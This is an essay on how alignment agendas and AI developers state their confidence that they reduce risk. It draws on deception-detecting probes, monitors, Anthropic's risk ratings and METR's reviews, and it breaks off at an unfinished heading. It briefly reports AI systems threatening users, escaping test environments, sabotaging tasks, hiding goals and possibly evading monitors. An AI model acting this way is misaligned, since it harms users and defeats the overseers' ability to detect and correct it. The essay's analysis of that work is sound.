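# How alignment research agendas should state their confidence that they will reduce risk

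## What does an alignment agenda claim when it says it will reduce risk?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is highly capable. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to act against those intentions. Often the harm is small. For example, an early chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and hack them, which nobody had intended, but the user could close the window. Most alignment research is motivated by the larger worry that a far more capable system could come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible.

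Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this loss of control and describe experts as deeply split on how likely it is. Some find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The usual term for the worst outcomes is existential risk, which Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define as a risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Catastrophic risk is a looser term that also covers disasters humanity would recover from.

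A research agenda is a programme of related research with a stated goal and method. Arb Research, a group that reviews technical AI safety work every year, lists dozens of them, most with a line headed "theory of change". The phrase comes from evaluating public programmes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation*, a guide for federal evaluators, describes a theory of change as a chain of expected results together with what has to be true for each result to lead to the next, including the assumptions, risks, outside circumstances and any evidence for them.

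Suppose a small group has a research programme, the detector agenda, that aims to detect deception from a language model's internal workings. A language model produces text by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. The group collects transcripts in which a model lied and transcripts in which it told the truth, records the activations for each, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe then runs alongside the model, and any transcript with a high score goes to a human reviewer. The theory of change is that developers install the probe, it exposes a deceptive system early, they withdraw or retrain that system, and this prevents a catastrophe that would have begun with undetected deception. The group writes in its grant application, "This agenda will probably reduce catastrophic risk from AI."

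Some groups are working on lie and deception detectors. Arb Research's review lists uses for them, such as flagging suspicious behaviour, improving training, and auditing models before release, but gives no probability for any of these.

### Five claims in one sentence

The group's sentence could mean at least five things. Written out so that somebody could check them, they might run:

- **The technical claim.** By the end of 2028 the probe catches 95% of deliberate lies in a test that outsiders have designed, and flags no more than 1% of honest answers.
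- **The adoption claim.** The leading developers run it on their most capable models before any of those models could cause a catastrophe.
- **The scaling claim.** It goes on working on systems far more capable than any the group tested, including systems that could try to evade it.
- **The counterfactual claim.** Without the group, nobody would have supplied this safeguard, or one as good, in time.
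- **The risk claim.** Because of the agenda, the total probability of an AI catastrophe is at least one percentage point lower.

The technical claim has the best evidence, and the evidence has improved quickly. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained simple probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but reached 70 to 80% accuracy on larger ones and over 90% on versions trained to reason. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) built a training set of 163,016 labelled transcripts and tried more elaborate probes on AI agents doing computer tasks, some of which also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's score for the answer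 "Yes" with its score for "No". On one set of tasks, the best probe scored a randomly chosen act of sabotage above a randomly chosen innocent act 98.7% of the time, a measure called AUROC.

It is less clear whether that amounts to detecting deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. The kind of deception that matters for catastrophic risk is strategic, meaning that a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player's bluff is strategic in this sense, but a stick insect's camouflage and an opossum's reflex of playing dead are not. It can be very hard to tell which of these a language model's false statement resembles, especially when researchers told the model to play a deceiver. Hollinsworth and colleagues sensibly choose a narrower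 target, which is statements the model believes to be false, whatever the motive. But their sabotaging agents were following instructions, so we can infer little from the 98.7% about an agent that deceives for reasons of its own. The claim that "the technical problem is solved" could therefore be true of detecting statements the model believes to be false, but not of detecting strategic deception, which is the target in the theory of change.

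The adoption claim is that companies will use what the agenda produces. Text-reading monitors, AI models that read another model's output and look for trouble, already existed when agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside organisations in 2026. Hollinsworth and colleagues are not sure why nobody had applied such monitors to those agents, but think cost is a likely reason. Bengio and colleagues expect commercial competition to push companies towards cutting safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. Probes are cheap to run, which counts in the detector agenda's favour, but they still produce false alarms that somebody has to read. In one test by FAR.AI, the organisation behind *Telling FIBS*, a probe caught 94% of lies about a hidden goal and wrongly flagged 3% of honest denials. If one denial in a thousand were a lie in actual use, then among 100,000 denials the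 probe would catch 94 of the 100 lies and raise 2,997 false alarms. A company might well switch off a probe that raises about 32 false alarms for every lie it catches.

Both teams found that probes did better on larger models, which is encouraging for the scaling claim. But a trend among today's models may be weak evidence about a system that understands how people are monitoring it. Smith and colleagues allow that detectors trained on simple cases might generalise to complicated ones, as has happened elsewhere in machine learning, but nobody can check this without examples of the complicated ones. *Impact stories for model internals*, a write-up of a 2023 workshop session for AI researchers, adds that a powerful enough model could make its internals look innocent too, though this would take much more advanced abilities. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether current safeguards will be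 effective enough for more capable systems. The issue has become more pressing as interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, have changed their approach. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models in favour of work it can test on proxy tasks, which are present-day tasks that stand in for the eventual problem. This makes the technical claim much easier to check, but the scaling claim then also depends on how closely the proxy tasks match the eventual problem.

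Testing the counterfactual claim means comparing what an agenda produces with whatever would have been used instead. In the FAR.AI tests, the best text-reading monitors scored 97.7% on tasks where the best probe scored 98.7%, and 97.6% against 98.0% on a second set. These monitors could not see the agents' written reasoning, which the strongest text monitors do use. Without probes, monitoring might be only slightly less accurate, but it would cost much more. Reading the text also cannot help at all when a lie and a true statement use the same words. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models give the same denial of the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth, and a probe could tell them apart almost perfectly. The detector agenda therefore has no close substitute if dangerous deception is mostly of this kind, but it has several if dangerous deception is mostly sabotage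 that is visible in a log file.

There might also have been no deception to detect. In a comment on *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability*, Neel Nanda's catalogue of ways such research might help, one reader said that tools used during training help only if deception would occur without them and they remove it. Even if both conditions hold, another team might have published the same probe six months later. A theory of change alone does not settle these questions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat states that theory-based evaluation assesses whether a programme contributed to a result by checking each link in the chain, and does not compare the result with a world that lacked the programme. Every arrow in the detector group's diagram could therefore be sound even if the world would have been as safe without the group.

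The remaining claim is that the probe will reduce risk. Deception by AI systems is only one of several sources of catastrophe, and the probe would not detect a person using a perfectly honest model to help build a weapon. Even for deception, detection addresses only part of the risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and they place monitoring under exposure because it helps people notice and avoid a dangerous system but does not make the system less dangerous. The probe could even increase risk. *Impact stories for model internals* includes a warning that progress in interpretability might create a false sense of security, which might lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

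Hendrycks and Mazeika would object to part of this list. They ask researchers to fill in a questionnaire on how their work reduces existential risk, but they think it simplistic to demand that every project show how it would directly prevent a disaster. Accidents in complex systems have many diffuse causes, and research can help by making safety features cheaper or by improving a field's habits. This seems right, and it means that the detector agenda might lower risk even if nobody installs its probe, for example by giving other researchers a test set to aim at. But this indirect route leaves the word "probably" just as unclear, and it is a different theory of change with its own assumptions, so a group that relies on it should say so.

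### Likely and very unlikely at once

Suppose a funder asks the leader of the detector group how sure she is. She thinks about her latest results and says 75%. The funder then asks how sure she is that the agenda will reduce the probability of catastrophe by a full percentage point, and she says 2%. Both answers are sincere, and they are consistent because they address different claims.

A claim that requires several other things to be true cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. Leaving indirect routes aside, the risk claim requires all the other claims to be true. If she gives timely adoption a 20% chance, the risk claim cannot be above 20%, however good the probe is, and each further requirement can only lower it (how to multiply such steps is a separate problem). Even a 2% chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe by a whole percentage point may be well worth funding.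 But the funder would be mistaken to hear "likely" in answer to the first question and record it as the answer to the second.

### Degrees of belief and how to score them

Her 75% is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, since nobody will run the detector agenda a hundred times and count the successes. One way to interpret it is that she would consider 75 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the technical claim comes true. Two people with the same facts can hold different degrees of belief, and judging which of them was right usually takes a record of many predictions rather than a single outcome.

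Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, give probabilities for the same ten claims, five of which turn out to be true. Ana gives every claim 50%. Ben gives 80% to five claims, four of which are true, and 20% to the other five, one of which is true. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities match how often the claims are true. Ben's forecasts are more useful, so calibration cannot be the only measure of a good forecast.

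The Brier score distinguishes Ana's forecasts from Ben's. It is the average, over all the claims, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower score is better. Ana's gap is always 0.5, so her score is 0.25. Ben has eight claims where the gap is 0.2 (0.04 when squared) and two where it is 0.8 (0.64 when squared), so his score is 0.16. If Ben had exaggerated by saying 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%, eight of his gaps would have been 0 and two would have been 1, giving him a worse score of 0.20 even though he knew just as much. Over many forecasts, the score rewards people for stating the probabilities they believe.

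The score comes from meteorology. Brier (1950) wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for weather forecasters, who by his account had been arguing for more than half a century over how to check their forecasts. They had new weather to check them against every day. An alignment group can build up a record on technical claims, and to some extent on adoption, because those claims prove true or false within a few years. Nobody can score the risk claim this way, because it compares the actual world with one in which the group never existed, and we can observe only the actual world.

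### Words, numbers and scenarios

The group can state its confidence in words ("the agenda is likely to reduce risk"), as a number ("we give the technical claim 75%"), or by describing scenarios. For example, it could say that the probe adds little to existing monitors if models keep reasoning in readable text, but may be the main safeguard left if they stop.

Which claim a stated confidence refers to can change who gets funded. A funder with enough money for one grant might have to choose between the detector group and a rival that wants to work with developers on a common standard for monitoring. The detector group writes that success is "likely", but it means the technical claim and would put its chance of reducing risk at 2%. The rival writes that it has "a small chance" of reducing risk, by which it means about 5%. A funder who goes by the words will pick the detector group, even though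 the rival gives the higher estimate for reducing risk.

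## How do alignment researchers and AI developers word their confidence now?

Few alignment researchers seem to have published a probability that their own agenda will work. John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, is an exception. In *The Plan* (2021), he gives his agenda "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time". The plan is to clear up some basic confusions about what an agent is, then build an AI that learns human values correctly and acts on them, and to do both before somebody else's AI kills everyone. His median estimate of the time left was 10 to 15 years.

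Wentworth's "better than 50/50" is a number, but it could mean 51% or 95%. It covers the whole plan, so it combines the technical claim with the scaling claim, that the result will work on a system powerful enough to be dangerous. Whether it covers adoption is less clear. Wentworth jokingly writes the plan as four steps, with an ellipsis for the third and "profit!" for the fourth, and a developer would have to take up his results roughly where the ellipsis is. The number leaves out the counterfactual claim. Wentworth thinks partial progress on understanding agents is worth far more than extra effort on anything else, but he doesn't estimate how much more.

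Wentworth is unusually open about where his estimates come from. He calls the 10 to 15 years a gut estimate. He also eyeballed the rate of progress and expected the field to go from not knowing which questions to ask to having "a general roadmap and toolset" in about five years. Those five years end in December 2026, and it is hard to say whether he was right, because he would also have counted the forecast as met if he had a workable approach that nobody else had joined. *Theory*, a page on Arb Research's 2025 review website, still lists the theory of natural abstractions, which is central to his plan, as one of nine agendas. He also hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate by the middle of 2022, a forecast that is much easier to check.

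Paul Christiano expressed his confidence in words, not numbers, when he described the plans of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded in 2021. Its first aim was to find an algorithm, or at least ideas for one, that worked well in practice and that AI companies could adopt straight away. If that succeeded, he was "reasonably optimistic" about demonstrating its value and getting companies to use it. His claim about adoption is therefore conditional on technical success, for which he gave no probability. Suppose "reasonably optimistic" means 70%. A funder who gives the technical project a 50% chance of success should then expect a 35% chance of adoption, and one who gives it 10% should expect 7%. Both estimates are compatible with what Christiano said. He added that even if adoption was hard, the field would be better off with a good proposal to argue for, which is an indirect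 route to lower risk.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and gave it four years and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said success was not guaranteed but that it was optimistic. It broke up the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. Arb Research reviewed the field at the end of 2025 and found no named successor to the team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, only the personal views of one OpenAI researcher.

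None of this shows whether the research could have succeeded. But a funder relying on the announcement would have needed to know how likely the team was to last four years, and researchers who say they are optimistic about a technical problem are probably not thinking about that. The same problem affects the detector group, whose 75% for the technical claim is worth less if the group has a one in three chance of closing by 2028, unless she has already allowed for that.

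Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) has separate headings for the technical problem ("The technical problems of AI safety are solved") and for adoption ("AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law"). Both are goals, although the present tense makes them look like results. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes that the company controls some outcomes directly and will succeed at others only by working with partners. This distinction is sensible, and the report could naturally have given a separate probability for each kind of outcome. In 2023, Anthropic instead described three scenarios for how hard alignment might be.

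### Twenty-two theories of change

Arb Research tried to cover all the technical work it could find, so its review offers a broader sample of the field than a few well-known statements do. None of the first 22 theories of change in the review contains a probability or the words "likely" or "probably". These 22 cover "iterative alignment" (adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs), training data, written rules for models, the monitoring of models' reasoning, and the first few interpretability agendas.

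The most common way to express confidence is the word "can". In ten of the 22, the reviewers write that people can use the method to detect, prevent or reduce something. For example, the theory of change for data filtering is that "we can prevent the model from learning dangerous capabilities" by choosing what goes into its training data. A reader learns from this that the method is possible, but the statement would be true whether the chance of success were 3% or 90%.

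Some entries do state conditions. In the one on monitoring models' written reasoning, the reviewers note that the method relies on that reasoning staying faithful to what the model is doing. The entry on iterative alignment, an approach that they estimate occupies more than 500 full-time staff, is mostly a list of assumptions. The word "assume" appears eight times, the last time after "maybe". Two of the assumptions are that models find it hard to deceive without practice, and that training for wanted behaviour will also remove the unwanted kind. The reviewers were right to write these down, because a sceptic can now say which one she rejects. But they don't give a probability for any of them, so a reader cannot tell which ones they consider nearly certain and which they only hope are true.

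Twenty of the 22 entries also have a "target case", which describes how difficult a situation the work is meant for. Eleven target the average case, seven a pessimistic case and one the worst case, while one has a target that varies. A target case is closer to a scenario than to a probability. An agenda for the average case might be very likely to help if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and useless otherwise.

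The nine agendas on the *Theory* page don't include probabilities either. One is based on the worry that probes will not transfer to later AI systems if those systems run on a different kind of computing substrate from today's. This bears on the detector agenda's scaling claim, but the entry does not include an estimate of how likely it is. Another agenda aims to prove that a safety process will meet some specification in the limit, given enough data, training time and network capacity. A proof would make that conditional statement certain, but it would not show whether any developer will ever have enough of all three.

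There are two reasons not to read too much into the count. The reviewers wrote these summaries, spending about two hours on each entry, and may have left out numbers that appear in the agendas' own papers. A one-line theory of change is also meant to explain how an agenda would work, so it may be unreasonable to expect a forecast there. Even so, somebody comparing agendas would find many mechanisms in the review and no way to tell which ones the researchers believe in most.

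### Epistemic status notes and confidence tags

Alignment researchers are generally open about uncertainty. Many publish on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where posts commonly open with a line headed "epistemic status", which might say "speculative, written in an afternoon". Arb Research's reviewers don't use the heading, but they similarly warn that they are specialists in almost none of the work they cover.

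A note like this helps a reader decide how much to rely on the post, but it describes analytic confidence, meaning how well founded a judgement is, rather than the likelihood that the main claim is true. Someone could rightly think a claim 95% likely after an afternoon's work, or give an agenda a 5% chance of success after studying it for three years.

Gwern Branwen, an essayist whom many alignment researchers read, puts a confidence tag on the pages of his website. His scale has eight steps: certain, highly likely, likely, possible, unlikely, highly unlikely, remote and impossible. He adapted it from Rachel Kesselman's study of the words American intelligence analysts used in their estimates. Among other changes, he replaced her middle term, for chances a little better or worse than even, with "possible". This seems worse, since a one in a thousand chance is also possible. Each tag also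 applies to a whole page, although a long essay contains many claims.

*Reasoning Transparency*, a guide Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2017 for Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, asks writers to indicate how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. A group developing a detector that followed the guide would have to do this separately for the test result, for adoption and for the effect on risk. But the guide lets writers choose between words and percentages, so two groups could both follow it and mean quite different things by "likely".

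### Anthropic's risk ratings

The best-documented use of verbal labels in the field is in Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from models it has already built, whereas researchers who propose an agenda claim that their work will make a future catastrophe less likely. A rating of "very low" does not mean that alignment research has lowered the risk, because the models may not be capable enough to do much damage. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic mainly on these grounds. The three reviewers, who work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave a best guess that the risk in July 2026 was low, but credited limited capabilities more than alignment training or safeguards.

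Anthropic began its risk reports with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It then reported on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and on a stronger model in its *Alignment Risk Update*, dated April 7, 2026. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the period up to July 15. The ratings for misalignment were as follows.

| Date of report | Models | Anthropic's rating |
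|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed as of summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |

In April Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept the label "very low". It said right after the label that the risk was "higher", which could mean a tenth higher or ten times higher. In the same passage, the company says it will have to speed up its work on mitigations to "keep risks low", apparently using "low" in a general sense that includes "very low". By August, "low" was a separate, worse rating.

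In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz does not think "very low", "low" or "medium" has a strict definition. Anthropic defines other terms carefully. For instance, it defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context, and it explains what makes misalignment severe, known or pervasive. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the risk "medium". Without a scale, we cannot tell whether he thinks a catastrophe is more likely than Anthropic does, or whether they agree on the likelihood and use the words differently.

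The missing scale matters more because Anthropic treats risk as something one could calculate. It defines the risk from misalignment as total expected harm, counting only catastrophic harm that nothing prevents. For each kind of misalignment it then breaks this down into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

This is a good way to lay out an argument because it shows that risk can be small if misalignment is rare, if it does little damage, or if somebody stops it in time. However, the factors are described in words instead of given values. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, collects these words in a table with eight entries. Four are "low", and the others are "high", "very low", "somewhat low" and "not mentioned".

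For one kind of misalignment, which would be severe, unknown to Anthropic and present across a wide range of inputs, the product is "very low" times "not mentioned" times "somewhat low". Two readers who accept every step of the argument could still interpret these terms differently. If one takes "very low" to be 0.1% and "somewhat low" to be 10%, while the other takes them to be 5% and 40%, then, leaving out the missing factor, the first gets 0.01% and the second gets 2%, which is 200 times as high.

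"Somewhat low" is the LessWrong author's phrase. Anthropic's heading describes catastrophic harm of this kind as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". That sounds like the probability that somebody prevents the harm, but the formula requires the fraction of the harm that remains. One can convert between them if mitigation is all or nothing, but partial mitigation would require another number. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's claim because misalignment that nobody has noticed is unlikely to have been mitigated. He then softens this by remarking that "somewhat likely" is "not that likely", so it is hard to tell how much he and Anthropic disagree.

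Verbal statements of confidence are also hard to combine. Anthropic gives four arguments for its third claim, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". According to their headings, two of the arguments make it "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger wording if they are independent. For example, suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability of such misalignment, and each "unlikely" argument alone would lower it to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" argument to 35%. If the arguments are independent, all four lower it to about 2%. If they all rest on the same evidence, she should stop at about 20%.

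Anthropic concedes that many of its claims would fail together if its models turned out to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. If Anthropic put numbers on those claims, readers could at least see how much independence it was assuming between them.

The final step has a similar problem. Besides the risks it itemizes in this way, Anthropic rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so, as Mowshowitz points out, the overall rating can be no better than "low". Yet he also quotes Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely still support" an overall rating of "very low". Both statements could be true only if "low" and "very low" overlap, or if Anthropic was using "low" loosely in one of them.

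Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty, but said the underlying arguments probably still justified the old label. On this account, Anthropic may have become less confident in its estimate without changing the estimate much. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the change as a higher estimate, which is the natural reading. Readers who see only the two labels can't tell whether the model became more dangerous or Anthropic became less certain.

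In the same report's section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". Correcting the record in public is good practice, but the change in wording doesn't show how large the error was. Few people would mind if the February estimate was out by a factor of two, but an error of a factor of fifty should make them trust the current ratings much less.

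Anthropic uses numbers where it can measure something and otherwise states its judgment in words. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 could diagnose 62.8% of a set of past technical problems at the company, and that Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Anthropic gives no such figure for the risks of automating research and development because, it says, the probabilities are hard to assess and "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". It says only that very large impacts are "at least plausible" if AI comes to do nearly everything that people now do in research.

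This is an honest explanation, but it is not a very good reason to withhold numbers. If staff disagree, Anthropic could publish the range of their answers, which would show readers how much they disagree. The phrase "at least plausible" hides the disagreement, because everyone at the company can agree to it, whether they would say 10% or 90%.

### METR's reviews of the ratings

METR has reviewed several of these reports, sometimes with access to material that Anthropic has not made public. Even so, it has not always kept to Anthropic's labels. In its review of the pilot report, METR (2025) agrees overall with Anthropic that the risk is "low", although Anthropic had written "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2026), reviewing the February report on Opus 4.6, repeated the full phrase "very low but not negligible". The reviewers may have been more cautious the first time, or they may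 have seen no important difference between "low" and "very low". Readers could tell which if the two labels had stood for published ranges.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examines the claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic based this claim mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

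Somebody who put the chance at 45% would therefore have had to tick the same box as somebody who put it at 0.1%. Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. The survey showed that 15 people thought the chance was below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up conversation, but it did not show that the chance was very low.

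METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage. The free percentage seems better, because with only the extra option, everyone between 1% and 50% would still give the same answer, including researchers who were worried but unconvinced. METR also doubts that staff are well calibrated about such things, based on its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, so more precise answers might still have been wrong. But Anthropic could have scored them three months later, whereas it would learn very little from scoring 15 answers of "below 50%".

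METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of the model and on the absence, after months of public use, of any credible report of Opus 4.6 substantially automating a risky field of science. It called the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". In its table of claims, METR is "uncertain" whether Anthropic's argument about capabilities is enough to consider the risk low, but agrees that the risk is very low. The first entry is about Anthropic's inference, and the second is about the conclusion, which METR reached from other evidence. An outsider who knew only that METR agreed with the label would not know that it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

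The reviews of the August report have the same pattern. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that misalignment risk was low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it calls it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is a doubling in the pace of AI progress because of automation. "Plausible" is vague, but the threshold is fairly definite, so a percentage would have been easy to add. A reader who takes "plausible" to mean 10% will probably give the warning little weight, while one who takes it to mean 60% will think Anthropic probably failed to notice that its models had crossed the threshold.

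There seems to be no published experiment on how readers interpret confidence labels on alignment work, such as an agenda's "promising" or Anthropic's "very low". The closest evidence is an occasional reporting slip. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) gave Anthropic's February rating for Opus 4.6 as "low, but not negligible", omitting the word "very". Six months later, Anthropic's new rating differed from the old one only in dropping that word. This anecdote doesn't show what probability the reporter or the readers had in mind. A cheap survey could test this properly by asking researchers, funders and journalists to put a percentage on the same sentence and comparing their answers.

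## Do readers agree on what probability words mean?

People agree fairly well about what a few probability words mean and poorly about many others. Researchers have surveyed people on this for decades, though with questions about rain, illness and foreign governments rather than alignment.

A survey of NATO officers had only 23 participants, so one or two odd answers could greatly widen the range for a word. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) traces that survey to a handbook by Barclay. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports answers from 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. His questionnaire listed 41 expressions without context. Respondents marked the chances out of 100 that each one conveyed, in steps of ten, and Wark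 averaged the marks if someone chose several. He counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents came within ten points of the most frequent answer.

| Expression | Analysts' most frequent answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% | 94% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% | 86% |
| Likely | 70 | 83% | not asked |
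| Unlikely | 20 | 80% | 79% |
| Could | 50 | 60% | 56% |
| Believe | 70 | 55% | 54% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% | 55% |

Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed the test, including "likely", but the test is lenient. It counted two analysts as agreeing even if one took "likely" to mean 60% and the other 80%, and 17% of analysts still fell outside that range. "Probably" did better than "likely", yet Wark's graph shows its significant range as 50% to 90%.

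Readers agreed much less on the vaguer words, including "could", which is close to the "can" that appears in so many of Arb Research's theories of change. The most frequent answer for "could", "might" and "possibly" was 50. This doesn't show that people think an event that could happen has an even chance of happening, because Wark's rule also recorded a 50 for anyone who thought "possibly" covered everything from 10 to 90. His list did not include "promising" and "plausible", which are common in alignment writing.

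In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) tabulated the average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly from study to study, even though the questions and contexts differed. The exception was "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller similarly found that doctors, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same median values for 12 expressions.

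However, two groups can have the same average even if their members disagree a great deal. Suppose half the people in each group take "likely" to mean 55% and the other half take it to mean 85%. Both groups average 70%, but one person picked at random from each group would have an even chance of being 30 points apart. Only a few people read a grant application, so the average doesn't help the applicant much. In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of the field, Teigen (2022) describes the evidence as general agreement between groups combined with large differences between individuals.

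### Is the spread only carelessness?

People may give different percentages for the same phrase because they understand it differently, or because each person's answers vary from day to day. To distinguish these explanations, Budescu and Wallsten (1985), in *Consistency in interpretation of probabilistic phrases*, questioned psychology graduate students and faculty more than once. Answers varied far more between people than within the same person, as they did in earlier work with US Army personnel and later work with children. Participants also disagreed when they only ranked the phrases, so differences in how they used the percentage scale cannot fully explain the disagreement.

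People seem to be less consistent when they choose probability words than when they interpret them. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which 20 people put 11 probabilities into words six times each, using 111 different phrases in total. In about half the cases, the use of a phrase varied more within one person than between people. A funder could therefore learn how a reviewer interprets "likely" by asking her once, but asking an applicant once might not settle what he will mean by it in his next report.

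Interpretations of probability words also vary more than most people seem to realize. Teigen cites several studies for this finding, including a 1988 study he conducted with Brun. Budescu and Wallsten call the result an "illusion of communication", in which the writer and the reader both think they have understood each other.

### Measuring how well a word fits

Asking readers for one percentage per word doesn't show the range of probabilities they think the word covers. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) represented a word by a membership function, which assigns each probability a value from 0 (the word does not fit at all) to 1 (it definitely fits). They inferred these values by showing participants two spinners with different probabilities and asking which one the word described better, and by how much.

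Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, compared this with a quicker method. Twenty graduate students saw a phrase above a single spinner, part red and part yellow, with no numbers shown. They moved an arrow along a line to show how well the phrase described the chance of landing on yellow.

Suppose two grant reviewers, Mei and Tom, rate the word "likely" in this way. The figures are invented.

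| Probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Tom | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

For Mei "likely" fits 70% best, and at 90% she would expect a stronger word. For Tom it fits better the higher the probability. To summarise each row as one number, we can average the probabilities, weighting each by its rating:

Mei: (50 × 0.4 + 60 × 0.9 + 70 × 1.0 + 80 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.2) ÷ 3.0 ≈ 67%

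Tom: (50 × 0.0 + 60 × 0.2 + 70 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.8 + 90 × 1.0) ÷ 2.5 ≈ 80%

If Mei and Tom each accept "likely" for any probability rated 0.5 or higher, Mei accepts it for 60 to 80% and Tom for 70 to 90%. They could agree that "likely" describes a 75% forecast and never discover that they disagree about the word's range, which may be how the illusion of communication survives. The disagreement would matter if an applicant wrote "likely" and meant 60%, which would mislead Tom, or 90%, which would mislead Mei.

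Both types of reader exist. Rapoport and colleagues plotted 40 curves for "likely" and "probable", two for each person who judged one of these words. Twenty of the curves rose to a peak and then fell, like Mei's, while 17 kept rising, like Tom's. The students' direct ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.86 between two sessions usually held a day or two apart. The exact heights of the curves are less reliable, because the direct method tended to give higher values than the comparison of pairs, which made the words look vaguer. The direct method also agreed slightly less well with a separate ranking task.

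Numbers are also somewhat imprecise. In one experiment that Budescu and Wallsten review, people marked on an unnumbered line the highest and lowest points that a stated probability could represent. The gap between the two points was narrower for numbers than for words, but there was still a gap.

### How context changes the reading

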